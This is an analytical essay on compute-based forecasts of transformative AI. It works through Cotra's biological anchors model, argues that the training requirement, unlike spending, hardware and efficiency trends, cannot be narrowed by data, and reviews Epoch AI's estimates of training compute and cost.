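# Measurable trends and the unmeasured training requirement in compute-based AI forecasts

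## How does a compute-based forecast produce a date?

Compute-based forecasting estimates when artificial intelligence (AI) might reach a very high level of ability. Its users treat computation as the main limit on AI progress. They estimate how much computation a developer would need to create a system at that level, then work out when a developer could pay for that much.

Ajeya Cotra (2020), then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on AI risk among other things, made the best-known forecast of this kind in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post announcing the report, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux" and asked people not to share the charts without the report. It still had a large influence. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, noted in a 2022 summary that people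 working on AI governance had already used the results. Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, calls it the landmark forecast of the early 2020s, though he thinks its headline date, in the 2050s, "no longer seems plausible".

### The quantities

The forecast estimates the arrival date of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, Cotra said this would mean the world economy growing ten times faster, doubling about every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. She defined TAI by its effects to avoid arguments about whether a program has feelings, or whether one program or many would do the work. But this definition doesn't specify a system whose training compute can be estimated, so for the forecast she narrows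 the target to a "transformative model", a single trained model that would have this effect if people ran many copies of it.

To train a model, a developer adjusts its internal settings over a huge number of examples until it does a task well. Researchers measure a training run by its total FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. The totals are written in shorthand, so 3e34 means 3 followed by 34 zeros. Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5e24 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so a run of 2.5e27 FLOP would be three OOMs larger than PaLM's.

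Algorithmic efficiency improves as researchers find ways to reach the same performance with less computation. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying the FLOP of a training run by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. For example, if a developer in 2030 needs only a quarter of the FLOP that 2020 methods needed for the same result, a run of 1e28 FLOP in 2030 counts as 4e28 FLOP of effective compute on a 2020 base.

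Forecasts are built on computation partly because it has a standard unit, which data and algorithms lack. Epoch AI also gives a more substantive argument. Several algorithms that succeeded in the deep learning era were decades old, and they only began to beat their rivals when researchers could run them on much more hardware. Performance has also improved fairly regularly as training runs have grown.

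Another reason Cotra used computation is that it gives forecasters a common axis, though they may still disagree about where on it TAI belongs. She told Filan that people cannot agree on the vertical axis for a graph that extrapolates from what AI could do fifty years ago, twenty years ago and today. One person may see that AI has automated 0.1% of jobs and conclude that full automation is a thousand years away, while another may see that vision, hearing and language are more or less solved and conclude that it is a couple of years away.

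### The rule

Forecasts based on the brain's computing power go back to the 1990s. Ray Kurzweil, Marvin Minsky and others estimated the human brain's computing power, extrapolated the falling price of hardware, and expected human-level AI around the time a computer that powerful cost perhaps $1,000 or $10,000. Those dates mostly fell between 2010 and 2030. In the Filan interview, Cotra objects that these forecasters left out the cost of finding a program that makes such a computer behave like a brain. In machine learning, that search is training, which costs far more than running the finished model, so she asks when a developer could afford the training run.

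The calculation has a supply side and a demand side. On the supply side:

**effective compute in year *t* = spending × FLOP per dollar × efficiency gain since 2020**

Effective compute in a given year is the spending on that year's most expensive training run, multiplied by FLOP per dollar and by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2020. The result is in 2020-equivalent FLOP, and the forecast compares it with the training requirement, the FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. Transformative AI (TAI) becomes affordable in the first year in which effective compute reaches the training requirement.

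Cotra counts efficiency gains from better algorithms as a fall in the compute requirement over time, not as an increase in supply. Dividing the requirement by four gives the same year as multiplying the supply by four, so the choice usually doesn't matter. But her version lets her assume faster or slower algorithmic progress depending on how hard the training problem turns out to be.

The trends and the training requirement also differ in form. In Cotra's best-guess forecast, each trend is a single path, with one spending figure and one FLOP-per-dollar figure for 2040. The training requirement is a probability distribution, and she told Filan that it covers about 22 orders of magnitude. She built it from six biological anchors, such as the computation a brain performs over a lifetime or the computation all nervous systems performed over evolution.

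The probability that TAI is affordable by a given year is the share of the training requirement distribution that lies at or below that year's effective compute. If 30% of the distribution lies below 1e33 FLOP, and effective compute passes 1e33 in 2040, the model gives a 30% chance that TAI is affordable by 2040. All the spread in the dates of a single forecast therefore comes from uncertainty about the requirement, while the trends determine how quickly effective compute moves up through the distribution. Cotra handled uncertainty about the trends separately, by preparing conservative and aggressive forecasts alongside her best guess.

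Cotra's forecast estimates when someone could first afford to train one giant model, and she uses that date as a proxy for arrival. The real date could be earlier, since developers might get the same effect sooner by combining several specialised models or writing part of the system by hand. Epoch AI therefore suggests reading the forecast as a "soft upper bound", because training one enormous model is an unusually brute-force route. The real date could also be later if developers have the money and chips but lack the right data or training environments. On balance, Cotra thought her forecast gave too much probability to the next few years and too little to the distant future.

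The training run itself also takes time. Filan pointed out that a computer doing 1e20 operations per second would need about 100,000 days to perform 1e30 FLOP. Cotra replied that developers can often process a lot of training data in parallel, so she expected a modest delay for low and medium compute requirements, but she was much less sure about the largest ones.

A commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines* argued that someone who believes data is the real constraint can still use the method by assuming a much higher training requirement and replacing the efficiency trend with a guess about progress in data gathering. That seems correct, and this flexibility is a strength of the framework, but it also lets a user get almost any date by choosing a different requirement.

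### Cotra's assumptions and results

Cotra's projections run from 2025 to 2100. She expected spending on training to rise very fast between 2020 and 2025 and then to settle into a slower trend, so she treats 2025 as the starting line. From there, as Epoch AI summarises them, her assumptions are:

- **Spending** on the largest training run doubles every 2 years, up to a cap of 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She took the cap from past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.
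- **The price of computation** halves about every 2.5 years, and the decline levels off after about 6 OOMs.
- **Algorithmic efficiency** doubles every 2 to 3 years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor. This is slower than the measured record for image recognition, which was her main evidence.

The cap on spending eventually allows very large sums, because it is set at 1% of the largest economy's output and the model has that economy growing by 3% a year. Starting from US output of roughly $21 trillion in 2020, the cap passes $1 trillion in the early 2070s. Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*, a plain-language account of the report, likewise describes AI developers eventually spending $1 trillion or more on training large models.

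Put together, these assumptions and the requirement distribution give the following results.

| By the year | Probability that TAI is affordable |
|---|---|
| 2030 | about 8% |
| 2050 | about 47% |
| 2052 | 50% (the median) |
| 2100 | about 78% |

Cotra rounded the median down to 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than she had. Karnofsky rounds it up, giving about 50% by 2055, along with more than 10% by 2036 and about 80% by 2100. The 2036 figure mattered most to Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky had written in 2016 that there was at least a 10% chance of TAI within twenty years, and Cotra told Filan that a plausible case for TAI within ten to twenty years would be enough to change how the organisation spent its money.

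The probability is still well below 100% in 2100 because she reserved 10% for the possibility that all her anchors are too low, and because the highest anchor, around 1e41 FLOP, is out of reach for most or all of the century.

### One date, worked through

One example is a training requirement of 3e34 FLOP, the centre of the anchor to which Cotra gave the most weight.

The model starts in 2025 with a $1 billion budget for the largest training run and hardware that delivers 4e17 FLOP per dollar. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.5 years (the middle of her range), it quadruples between 2020 and 2025. A dollar then buys the equivalent of 1.6e18 FLOP at 2020 efficiency, and $1 billion buys 1.6e27.

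After that, three things grow at once. Falling prices multiply effective compute by 2^(1/2.5) a year, rising efficiency does the same, and rising spending multiplies it by 2^(1/2). Multiplied together:

**2^(1/2.5 + 1/2.5 + 1/2) = 2^1.3 ≈ 2.46 per year, or about 0.39 OOM**

The requirement of 3e34 is about 19 million times the starting point of 1.6e27, a gap of 7.3 OOMs. If effective compute grows by 0.39 OOM a year, it reaches the requirement in 18.6 years, around 2044.

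Spending reaches its cap of one percent of US output in about 2042, at roughly $400 billion, and from then on can grow only as fast as the economy. This delays the crossing by less than a year, so the forecast is still 2044. Here is the path with the cap included.

| Year | Spending on the largest run | FLOP per dollar | Efficiency gain since 2020 | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4e17 | 4× | 1.6e27 |
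| 2030 | $5.7 billion | 1.6e18 | 16× | 1.4e29 |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6.4e18 | 64× | 1.3e31 |
| 2040 | $181 billion | 2.6e19 | 256× | 1.2e33 |
| 2045 | $439 billion | 1.0e20 | 1,024× | 4.6e34 |

The 2030 row also gives a rough check on the published 8%. By then effective compute has passed the centre of Cotra's lowest anchor (about 1e28 FLOP, with 5% of the weight) but is still nearly three OOMs short of the centre of the next one (about 1e32), so one would expect a probability a little above 5%.

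The report's median is 2052 rather than 2044 mainly because 3e34 is the median of one anchor, not of the whole distribution. That anchor has 30% of the weight. Anchors centred below it have another 30%, and the remaining 40% is split between anchors centred above it and the possibility that all the anchors are too low. If one ignores the overlap between anchors, about 45% of the probability lies at or below 3e34, so the median of the whole distribution is somewhat higher.

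Growth in effective compute also slows. Before 2042 it gains an OOM about every two and a half years, but once spending hits the cap, the next OOM takes about four. The simple path also lets algorithms improve forever, whereas Cotra limits their total gain to between 1 and 5 OOMs, depending on the anchor. By 2044 the path has assumed nearly 3 OOMs of algorithmic gains. Once the limit is reached, only cheaper hardware and economic growth add effective compute, and an OOM takes seven or eight years. The worked example doesn't show exactly how much of the eight-year difference comes from each cause, but they all push in the same direction.

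### Two kinds of input

The figures in the table above all extrapolate past trends in prices, spending and efficiency. Records of all three exist, so a forecaster can fit a trend and argue about how long it will last. There is no such record for the training requirement of 3e34, which came from reasoning about brains and about how training compute scales. A different anchor would have given a figure that differed by many orders of magnitude.

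Epoch AI draws this contrast in its 2022 summary. It calls the affordability question "relatively straightforward", because there are clear trends to extrapolate, and the question of the training requirement "significantly trickier", because the forecaster must first find something to compare a transformative model with. It also notes that trends can break, as hardware improvement might if Moore's law (the long-running, regular increase in the number of transistors on a chip) ends, and that it had found a widely cited estimate of growth in training computation too aggressive. Still, forecasters can use observations to correct their trends, whereas their estimate of the requirement depends on which analogy they find convincing.

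## Why could data not narrow the training requirement?

Cotra had no transformative model to measure, so she started from the human brain, the only system that already had the abilities she cared about, and asked how much computation had gone into producing it. Her six anchors interpret that question in different ways. She gave each anchor a probability distribution over training FLOP and weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them.

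| Anchor | What sets the estimate | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32, times about 1,000 | 1e28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from feedback over seconds or minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | A model with a brain's computing power but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3e33 | 10% |
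| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from feedback over hours or days | 3e34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from feedback over months or years | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation of all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |
| None of these | The requirement is higher than any anchor suggests | not estimated | 10% |

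(Parameters are the internal settings that training adjusts.)

These weights come from Part 3 of Cotra's report. Epoch AI's summary swaps two of them, putting 15% on the short horizon and 20% on the long one. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 explainer on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the same weights as Cotra. The swap has a small effect on the forecast. With Cotra's weights, the anchors with medians below 3e34 hold 35% of the probability, compared with 30% under Epoch's, so about half of the distribution lies at or below 3e34, ignoring overlap. More of the gap between the worked example's 2044 and the published median of 2052 must then come from the slowdown in effective compute.

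Several of the medians include large adjustments that Cotra made by judgement. For the lifetime anchor, she assumed that a brain performs about 1e15 FLOP a second, which comes to 1e24 FLOP over the first billion seconds of life. That was only about ten times the computation that the AI lab DeepMind had already used for AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. She thought a machine would need more computation than a child, partly because children may be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language, so she multiplied the total by 1,000, a factor she says she chose "somewhat arbitrarily".

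For the evolution anchor, she assumed that the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode worm, roughly 1e4 FLOP a second, and that about 1e21 such animals were alive at any moment. Over 1e16 seconds of evolution, that gives 1e41 FLOP. She believed researchers could do better than evolution, for instance by using smaller populations and cleaner tests of fitness, but she did not lower the figure because she might also have missed some of the computation, such as whatever happened before true neurons appeared.

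The weights are also judgements. Cotra put an 80% probability on the long-horizon anchor, or something requiring less compute, being enough, but said she could see how someone would say a third. With a third, the median requirement would be above 1e38 FLOP, more than three orders of magnitude higher than hers.

### Effective horizon length

For the three neural network anchors, which hold 65% of the weight, Cotra worked out the requirement from a formula:

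**training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α**

- **F** is the FLOP the model performs per "subjective second", meaning the time it takes to process as much as a person does in one second. For a language model that is three or four words. Her median is 1e16, ten times her estimate for the brain.
- **P** is the number of parameters. Existing networks perform a fairly steady number of FLOP per parameter, so she derived P from F and got a median of about 3e14, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain.
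- **K × P^α** is the number of training examples the model needs. She fitted K and α to existing networks, and in her worked example K is 1,700 and α is 0.8.
- **H** is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds per example. It is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse.

Researchers could pin down K and α for today's tasks by training networks of many sizes and measuring how the need for data grows. At 3e14 parameters, an α of 1 instead of 0.8 multiplies the training requirement by about 800. Neuroscience can improve the estimate of F, which is still very uncertain. Astral Codex Ten reports that Joe Carlsmith, another Open Philanthropy researcher, put the brain at between 1e13 and 1e17 FLOP a second. An error in F affects both the compute per example and the number of examples, since a bigger model has more parameters and so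 needs more data. With α at 0.8, a tenfold error in F becomes a 63-fold error in the training requirement.

Researchers can learn very little from the same evidence about H, which Cotra calls her "biggest source of uncertainty". To measure it, they would need to know which training problem produces a transformative model, and then compare slightly different models on that problem. Until someone has built such a model, researchers can only guess which problem that is.

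Some tasks have an obvious horizon. In two examples from Astral Codex Ten, a slot machine player learns the result of a pull within a second, while someone who starts a company may wait ten years to find out how it went. A model that learns to predict the next word gets feedback at every word. But the length of a task doesn't always determine its horizon. A game of DOTA, a team video game, lasts about twenty minutes, and OpenAI's DOTA program learned to beat strong human players with a horizon of about two minutes. Its fast fighting was good enough to make up for mediocre strategy.

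Cotra's argument for a long horizon starts from how slowly current methods learn. AlphaStar played the equivalent of 400,000 years of StarCraft, whereas a professional player trains for a few years. A transformative model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does, because it would meet problems that its training data did not cover. She doubted that researchers could write such an efficient learning algorithm by hand. More likely, they would have to train a model to become good at learning, which is called meta-learning. Evolution did something similar to animals over many generations, each lasting months or years. If it takes about that long to tell which of two similar animals learns better, H could be months or years too.

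She also lists ways around this. Human judges can reward early steps that usually lead to good results later, much as adults praise a child for doing homework. A long decision may consist of short pieces of reasoning that a model can learn separately. Skills learned on short problems may carry over to longer ones, as the rules of arithmetic do from small numbers to large ones. Or the long-term part of a skill may be simple, so a model may need only a few long examples to learn it.

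Cotra used a simple model to see how these effects might combine. She assumed that skills play out over timescales from one second to a billion seconds, each ten times longer than the one before. Some fraction of the training data goes to the shortest timescale, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next, and so on. If the fraction is 80%, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If it is 20%, the average is 4.4 years. Both fractions look reasonable, but the second makes the training requirement about 150,000 times higher. Cotra initially leaned towards a long horizon but ended up very unsure. She found that differing intuitions about the horizon explained much of the disagreement among the people she talked to.

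So she split the range into three parts of three OOMs each: 1 to 1,000 seconds, 1,000 to a million seconds (about twelve days), and a million to a billion seconds (about 32 years). Within each part, every tenfold step is equally likely. Astral Codex Ten rounds the rest of the formula to 1e30, which makes it easy to see the effect:

| Horizon (H) | H in seconds | Requirement (H × 1e30) |
|---|---|---|
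| About half a minute | 32 | 3e31 |
| About 9 hours | 32,000 | 3e34 |
| About a year | 32 million | 3e37 |

These come close to her three medians. With every other term held fixed, the requirement rises from 1e30 to 1e39 FLOP across the full range of H, from one second to a billion. At the worked example's growth rate of 0.39 OOM a year, crossing those nine OOMs takes about 23 years, and much longer once spending reaches its cap.

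In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander says that results from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, rule out the short-horizon anchor, which is based on seconds, because existing systems can already do most tasks that take a person seconds and many that take hours. But METR's time horizon measures the length of task a finished system can complete, while H describes how much experience each training example has to contain. If a system learned mainly from short examples and could then do hours of work, that would support Cotra's idea that short-horizon skills carry over and make the short-horizon anchor more plausible. The absence of TAI as effective compute approaches 1e31 does count against that anchor, but less strongly than Alexander suggests.

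### What an absent result can show

Cotra works through one smaller case with the same formula. In 2020, nobody had trained a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She estimated what it would cost. A person needs hours of play to get good at a new game, so she set H at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. She assumed a network bigger than a bee's brain and smaller than a mouse's, with 3e9 parameters and 1e11 FLOP per subjective second:

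**3,600 × 1e11 × 1,700 × (3e9)^0.8 ≈ 2e25 FLOP**

At 1e17 FLOP per dollar, that would cost $200 million. (The report gives the parameter count as 1e11, which would make the total about 4e26 FLOP and the cost $4 billion. The count has to be 3e9 to give her stated answer.) She concluded that it was unsurprising nobody had done it, since the result wouldn't have been worth $200 million to anyone.

Under the genome anchor, the same feat would have cost only two or three million dollars, because the model would need one example for each of its 7.5e8 parameters. Several groups had tried to build models that learn this way, and none had succeeded. Cotra took this as substantial evidence against the genome anchor. But the failures gave her almost no evidence about whether the more expensive anchors were right, because under those anchors the attempts were still too small to work.

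If the training requirement were below C, the effective compute of the largest run so far, and developers had trained on suitable data, TAI would already exist. It doesn't, so a forecaster can delete the probability below C and scale up the rest until it adds to 100%. This doesn't change the relative odds of any two values above C. Someone who thought 1e32 was twice as likely as 1e38 before the run should still think so after it.

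Cotra applied this reasoning to the evidence available in 2020. She gave no probability to requirements below 1e23 FLOP, roughly the size of the AlphaStar run. Nobody had yet trained anything much larger, so for higher values she relied on what companies would have done. AlphaStar cost about $1 million to train, and a company would presumably have paid a few hundred million dollars for a transformative model if it could have trained one for that price. Because this argument weakens as the price rises, she reduced the probabilities between 1e23 and 1e27 by less at higher values and did not change those above 1e27. A requirement of 1e25, for example, kept about half its original probability.

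Cotra reports that the cut removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor, about 10% of the short-horizon anchor, and less than 5% of every other anchor. The lifetime anchor's median moved from 1e27 to 1e28, which was one of her reasons for giving it a weight of only 5%.

Five years of much larger training runs allow the same exercise with a higher cutoff. The largest run of 2025 used about 5e26 FLOP. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes an Epoch AI estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. That is a 243-fold gain over five years (3^5), so the run counts as about 1.2e29 FLOP of effective compute. If efficiency had grown sixfold each year instead, the run would count as 3.9e30.

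The lifetime anchor is the only one with its median below 1.2e29. Deleting it removes 5% of the probability, so the new median is the old 52.5th percentile. In Cotra's published forecast, the probability rises by about 1.5 percentage points a year around 2050, so the median date moves less than two years later.

The anchors overlap, so the cut also takes some probability from the low end of the others, chiefly the short-horizon anchor. The higher figure of 3.9e30 is just short of the short-horizon median, so a rough upper estimate removes half of that anchor and all of the lifetime anchor. This deletes 15% of the probability and moves the median to the old 57.5th percentile. The median date moves back about five years, and the median requirement rises by a little over one OOM in a distribution that covers about 22. The largest training runs grew several thousandfold between 2020 and 2025,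 but they barely changed what a user of this method should believe about the requirement.

Both versions of the update also push the date later, and no failed run can lower the estimate of the requirement. To lower it, a forecaster needs to tell how close a failed model came to TAI, which takes a scale that covers both existing models and TAI. Cotra tried using animals as the scale. Her framework implies that the models of 2020 should be much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, which she thought was not obviously inconsistent with what she saw. Astral Codex Ten asks what it would mean for a StarCraft program to be as impressive as a honeybee, which is hard to answer. Later forecasters replaced the brain anchors with benchmarks partly to get a better scale.

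A failed training run doesn't completely rule out the low end of the distribution. Developers may have used too little computation, or they may have used enough and trained on the wrong problem. Training a model only to predict text doesn't show whether the same computation would have been enough with months-long examples of scientific work. Cotra's anchors are conditional on developers having the right data and training environments. If they don't, a failure at 1e29 FLOP is weaker evidence against a requirement of 1e29 than assumed in the calculation above.

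### Why arrival would not settle it either

One might expect the requirement to become measurable once TAI exists, since somebody could then look up how much computation its training run used. But the developers would have used the algorithms of their own year, not those of 2020. Write E for the gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2020 and the year of arrival, and C for the FLOP of the successful run. Then, if the developers used no more than they needed:

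**C = R / E**

This is one equation with two unknowns, the training requirement and the rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose TAI arrives in 2035 after a run of 1e30 FLOP. The requirement could have been 1e33 FLOP, with algorithms improving a thousandfold in fifteen years, or about 1.6 times a year. It could also have been 1e36 FLOP, with a millionfold improvement, or about 2.5 times a year. Neither rate is absurd, and both lead to the same run in the same year, so no amount of this kind of data can separate the two quantities. Economists call this an identification problem.

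An independent estimate of E would solve this problem. Researchers can measure E for feats AI has already achieved by comparing how much computation older and newer methods need to reach the same score. For TAI, measuring E directly would mean training a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, which would take R FLOP. If R were 1e36 FLOP, that experiment would take a million times as much computation as the run that produced TAI.

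The indirect version assumes that efficiency gains on existing benchmarks carry over to transformative tasks, and forecasters disagree about whether this overstates or understates the gains on those tasks. Cotra expected slower gains on a transformative task, because researchers can't optimise directly for something nobody has built. Alexander argues in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that progress is faster on hard tasks, where researchers have not yet made the easy improvements, and that measured rates can differ by an order of magnitude between tasks. If he is right, the gain on an image-recognition test is a poor guide to the gain on TAI. His argument has good support for tasks that researchers have already solved, but applying it to TAI is an extrapolation.

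R may not be a finite number. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this point in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). If better algorithms merely halve the computation needed for a fixed result every two or three years, then researchers with the methods of 2006 should have been able to match AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, with 8 to 16 times as much computation. Yudkowsky doesn't believe they could have, because in 2006 researchers had no standard way to turn a lot more computation into a better result. The team that won the 2007 round of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 separate models because they had no way to get the same benefit from one large one. With the methods of that time, perhaps no amount of computation would have been enough to play Go like a professional. The same could be true of TAI and the methods of 2020, in which case E has no value either.

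A forecast can still get the date right, because the arrival year depends on R divided by E, and errors in the same direction can cancel. But these problems make it harder to tell afterwards whether a forecaster got R or E wrong. The same difficulty exists before arrival. The two cuts for 2025 differ by a factor of more than 30, entirely because of the assumption about E.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

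Yudkowsky's main complaint is that biology provides no information about the training requirement. He says the arrival date of AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power it takes to build AI at each level of knowledge. Forecasters have a good graph of the first, but he calls the last a "latent background parameter", about which we know almost nothing. He compares forecasters who study the brain to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because that is where they can see.

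Yudkowsky's main historical example is Hans Moravec, a roboticist who predicted in 1988 that strong AI would arrive around 2010. Moravec estimated from the retina that the brain performs 1e13 operations a second, and he extrapolated the growth of supercomputers to find out when they would match it. According to Yudkowsky, supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, two years from Moravec's date. Moravec's twenty-year forecast of the hardware trend was almost exactly right, but his forecast of strong AI failed because his estimate of what AI required was wrong.

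Yudkowsky also argues that the biological comparison would give an absurd forecast if applied to energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy so differently. He says they use computation just as differently, and that people accept the computation comparison only because they know less about computation than about energy.

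Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, replied the same year in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He says he would take an analysis of watts seriously if AI performance had improved steadily as power use rose, if machines with an insect's power budget had started to show insect-like abilities, and if no better measure were available. Computation meets these conditions much better than energy does, and a computer uses extra power mainly to do more computation. Karnofsky has the better argument about which measure to use. But a steady relationship between computation and performance shows only that more computation helps, not how much is enough for TAI, and Yudkowsky's objection is about that amount.

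In the other half of his reply, Karnofsky argues that Yudkowsky mistakes the report for a prediction that developers will build TAI by training one enormous network, and he quotes passages in which Cotra denies this. He treats the computation this crude method would require as a soft upper bound, so the anchors give a rough latest date for TAI, and a new method would only bring it sooner. He makes a similar point about evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. Researchers can probably use computation at least as well, so the amount evolution used is relevant as an upper limit even if it makes a poor median.

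A bound holds only if the crude route would work, and Yudkowsky had already suspected it wouldn't. He guessed that the exact GPT architecture, scaled up to the size of a brain and trained with the methods of the time, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander finds that the scaling laws (the regular gains in performance from larger training runs) have mostly held since then. That is evidence against Yudkowsky's guess, though developers have also changed their methods, for example by letting models use more computation while they answer. This evidence doesn't prove that the crude route would reach TAI, which a bound requires.

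A commenter on Karnofsky's post raised a different problem, that the evolution figure is too large to be much use for predicting dates. Karnofsky answered that, on the report's projections, the evolution anchor alone still gives about a 50% chance of TAI this century. That is informative to someone who thinks TAI is centuries away but of little use to someone choosing between 2030 and 2050. He more or less accepts this, saying that people who expect TAI soon for other reasons will find no argument in the report for changing their minds.

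I think Yudkowsky is wrong that biology tells us nothing, but his objection is stronger against the median. The brain shows that general intelligence is possible, and the computation evolution used is a sensible, if very loose, upper bound on what it takes to find it by search. The probability of TAI by 2100 rests partly on that bound. The median depends on how Cotra spread her weight between anchors 13 orders of magnitude apart, and an upper bound gives no guidance on that. Her report also does more than set bounds. In a passage that Karnofsky quotes, she says the most reasonable reading is "a rough central estimate for when TAI will be developed", because the reasons to expect it sooner and the reasons to expect it later roughly balance.

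Yudkowsky called the estimate both uninformative and predictably too high, and his imagined opponent points out that it is hard to hold both views. He concedes that there is "some justice" to this. He replies that the biological estimate gives very little information about dates, while his own model, which doesn't rely on biology, implies that Cotra's dates are too late. By his own account, then, his shorter timelines don't come from his criticism of the anchors, and someone could accept that criticism in full and still expect TAI in 2050 or later.

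Karnofsky's own median for TAI was about 40 years away, but he knew several people whose interpretations of the same anchors report gave them medians of 15 years or less. He mentions this to show that the method doesn't force anyone into a 30-year forecast. People who accepted the framework and had read the same evidence could still differ by 25 years, and they couldn't have learned who was closer from any training run available to them.

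## How precisely can spending, hardware prices and efficiency be measured?

Large training runs give forecasters little evidence about the training requirement, but they help measure the trends. Each run leaves a record of how many chips the developer used, for how many days and at what cost, and it produces a model that outsiders can test. Epoch AI and others use this information to estimate how fast spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency have grown.

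Estimates of spending, hardware prices and efficiency differ a lot in quality. If the interval around a growth rate narrows as researchers add data, they are probably measuring one stable quantity and mostly need more data of the same kind. If the interval doesn't narrow, the result may depend on choices that more data can't settle.

### Training compute

Spending multiplied by FLOP per dollar gives the FLOP used in a training run, and this product is often easier to estimate than either factor. Epoch AI uses the developer's published figure when there is one. Otherwise it estimates the FLOP from the model and its training data, or from the hardware and how long it ran.

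The calculation from the model is simple. A language model performs about six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) it trains on, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens:

**6 × 1.75e11 × 3e11 ≈ 3e23 FLOP**

This matches Epoch AI's figure for GPT-3, but it only works when the developer has published both numbers.

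The calculation from hardware multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run, and utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives Nvidia's H100 chip a peak of 9.9e14 FLOP a second and assumes, from past runs, a utilisation of 20% to 60%. For a 100-day run on 100,000 H100s, the estimate is 3.4e26 FLOP at 40% utilisation, but it could be anywhere from 1.7e26 to 5.1e26 even if the chip count and dates are known exactly. An analyst also has to know which number format the developer used, because the same chip does twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

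Epoch AI labels its records by confidence. "Confident" records should be right to within a factor of 3, "likely" ones to within a factor of 10, and "speculative" ones to within a factor of 30.

Errors this large affect the estimated growth rate less when the data cover more years. Researchers estimate the rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of training compute against release date, and the slope gives the annual growth. If the last point in a 14-year series were wrong by a factor of three, the growth rate calculated from only the first and last points would be off by about 8%. Over two years, the same error would change the rate by more than 70%.

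Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* fitted trend lines to several groups of models released up to May 2024, then refitted each line to 1,000 random resamples of the data to get an interval.

| Models included | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All notable models since 2010 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| Models among the ten largest when released, since 2010 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
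| The same group, counting only growth after a slowdown around 2018 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| The same again, with two AlphaGo programs included | 3.3× | 2.8–4.1× |
| Ten largest language models, after mid-2020 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |

The first two intervals don't overlap. Each describes the scatter around one trend line but leaves out the uncertainty about which models to include. For example, including the two AlphaGo programs, which used huge amounts of computation to simulate games, lowers the recent growth rate from 4.2× to 3.3× a year. Epoch AI excluded them as untypical of modern machine learning, which seems reasonable but is still a judgement. It summarised the growth as 4× to 5× a year. Its newer estimate for leading language models since 2020 is 5×, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×.

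Extrapolating from GPT-3 in May 2020 gives another check. Growth of 4× a year predicts a training run of 1e25 FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and growth of 5× predicts 3e25. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training used 2e25. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used about 5e26 FLOP, which implies growth of about 4.3× a year since GPT-3.

### Spending

The cost of a run depends on how much of the hardware's price is included. Epoch AI puts an H100 at $24,000 to $48,000 including its share of servers and networking, so the acquisition cost of the 100,000 chips in the example would be $2.4 billion to $4.8 billion. But the developer still owns the chips when the run ends, so it may be fairer to count only the value they lose during the run, which is the amortised cost. If hardware loses 36% of its value each year, as Epoch AI assumes, the amortised cost of 100 days of use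 is about $280 million to $550 million, plus electricity.

A third option is the price of renting the same chips from a cloud provider. The run takes 240 million chip-hours, which at an illustrative $2 an hour comes to $480 million. Cloud prices include the provider's profit and vary with demand, so they can change when the hardware cost hasn't. They are still useful when a developer rents its chips, or when outsiders know more about the cluster than about the run's FLOP.

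Choosing between amortised cost and acquisition cost can change the estimated cost of a training run almost tenfold. The choice would not affect the growth rate if every run lasted equally long, but Epoch AI finds that training times for leading language models have grown by about 1.4× a year since 2020. Using the same cluster for twice as long roughly doubles the amortised cost and leaves the acquisition cost unchanged. Amortised cost should therefore grow faster, and Epoch AI estimates growth of 3.5× a year for training costs and about 3× a year for the cost of the largest clusters.

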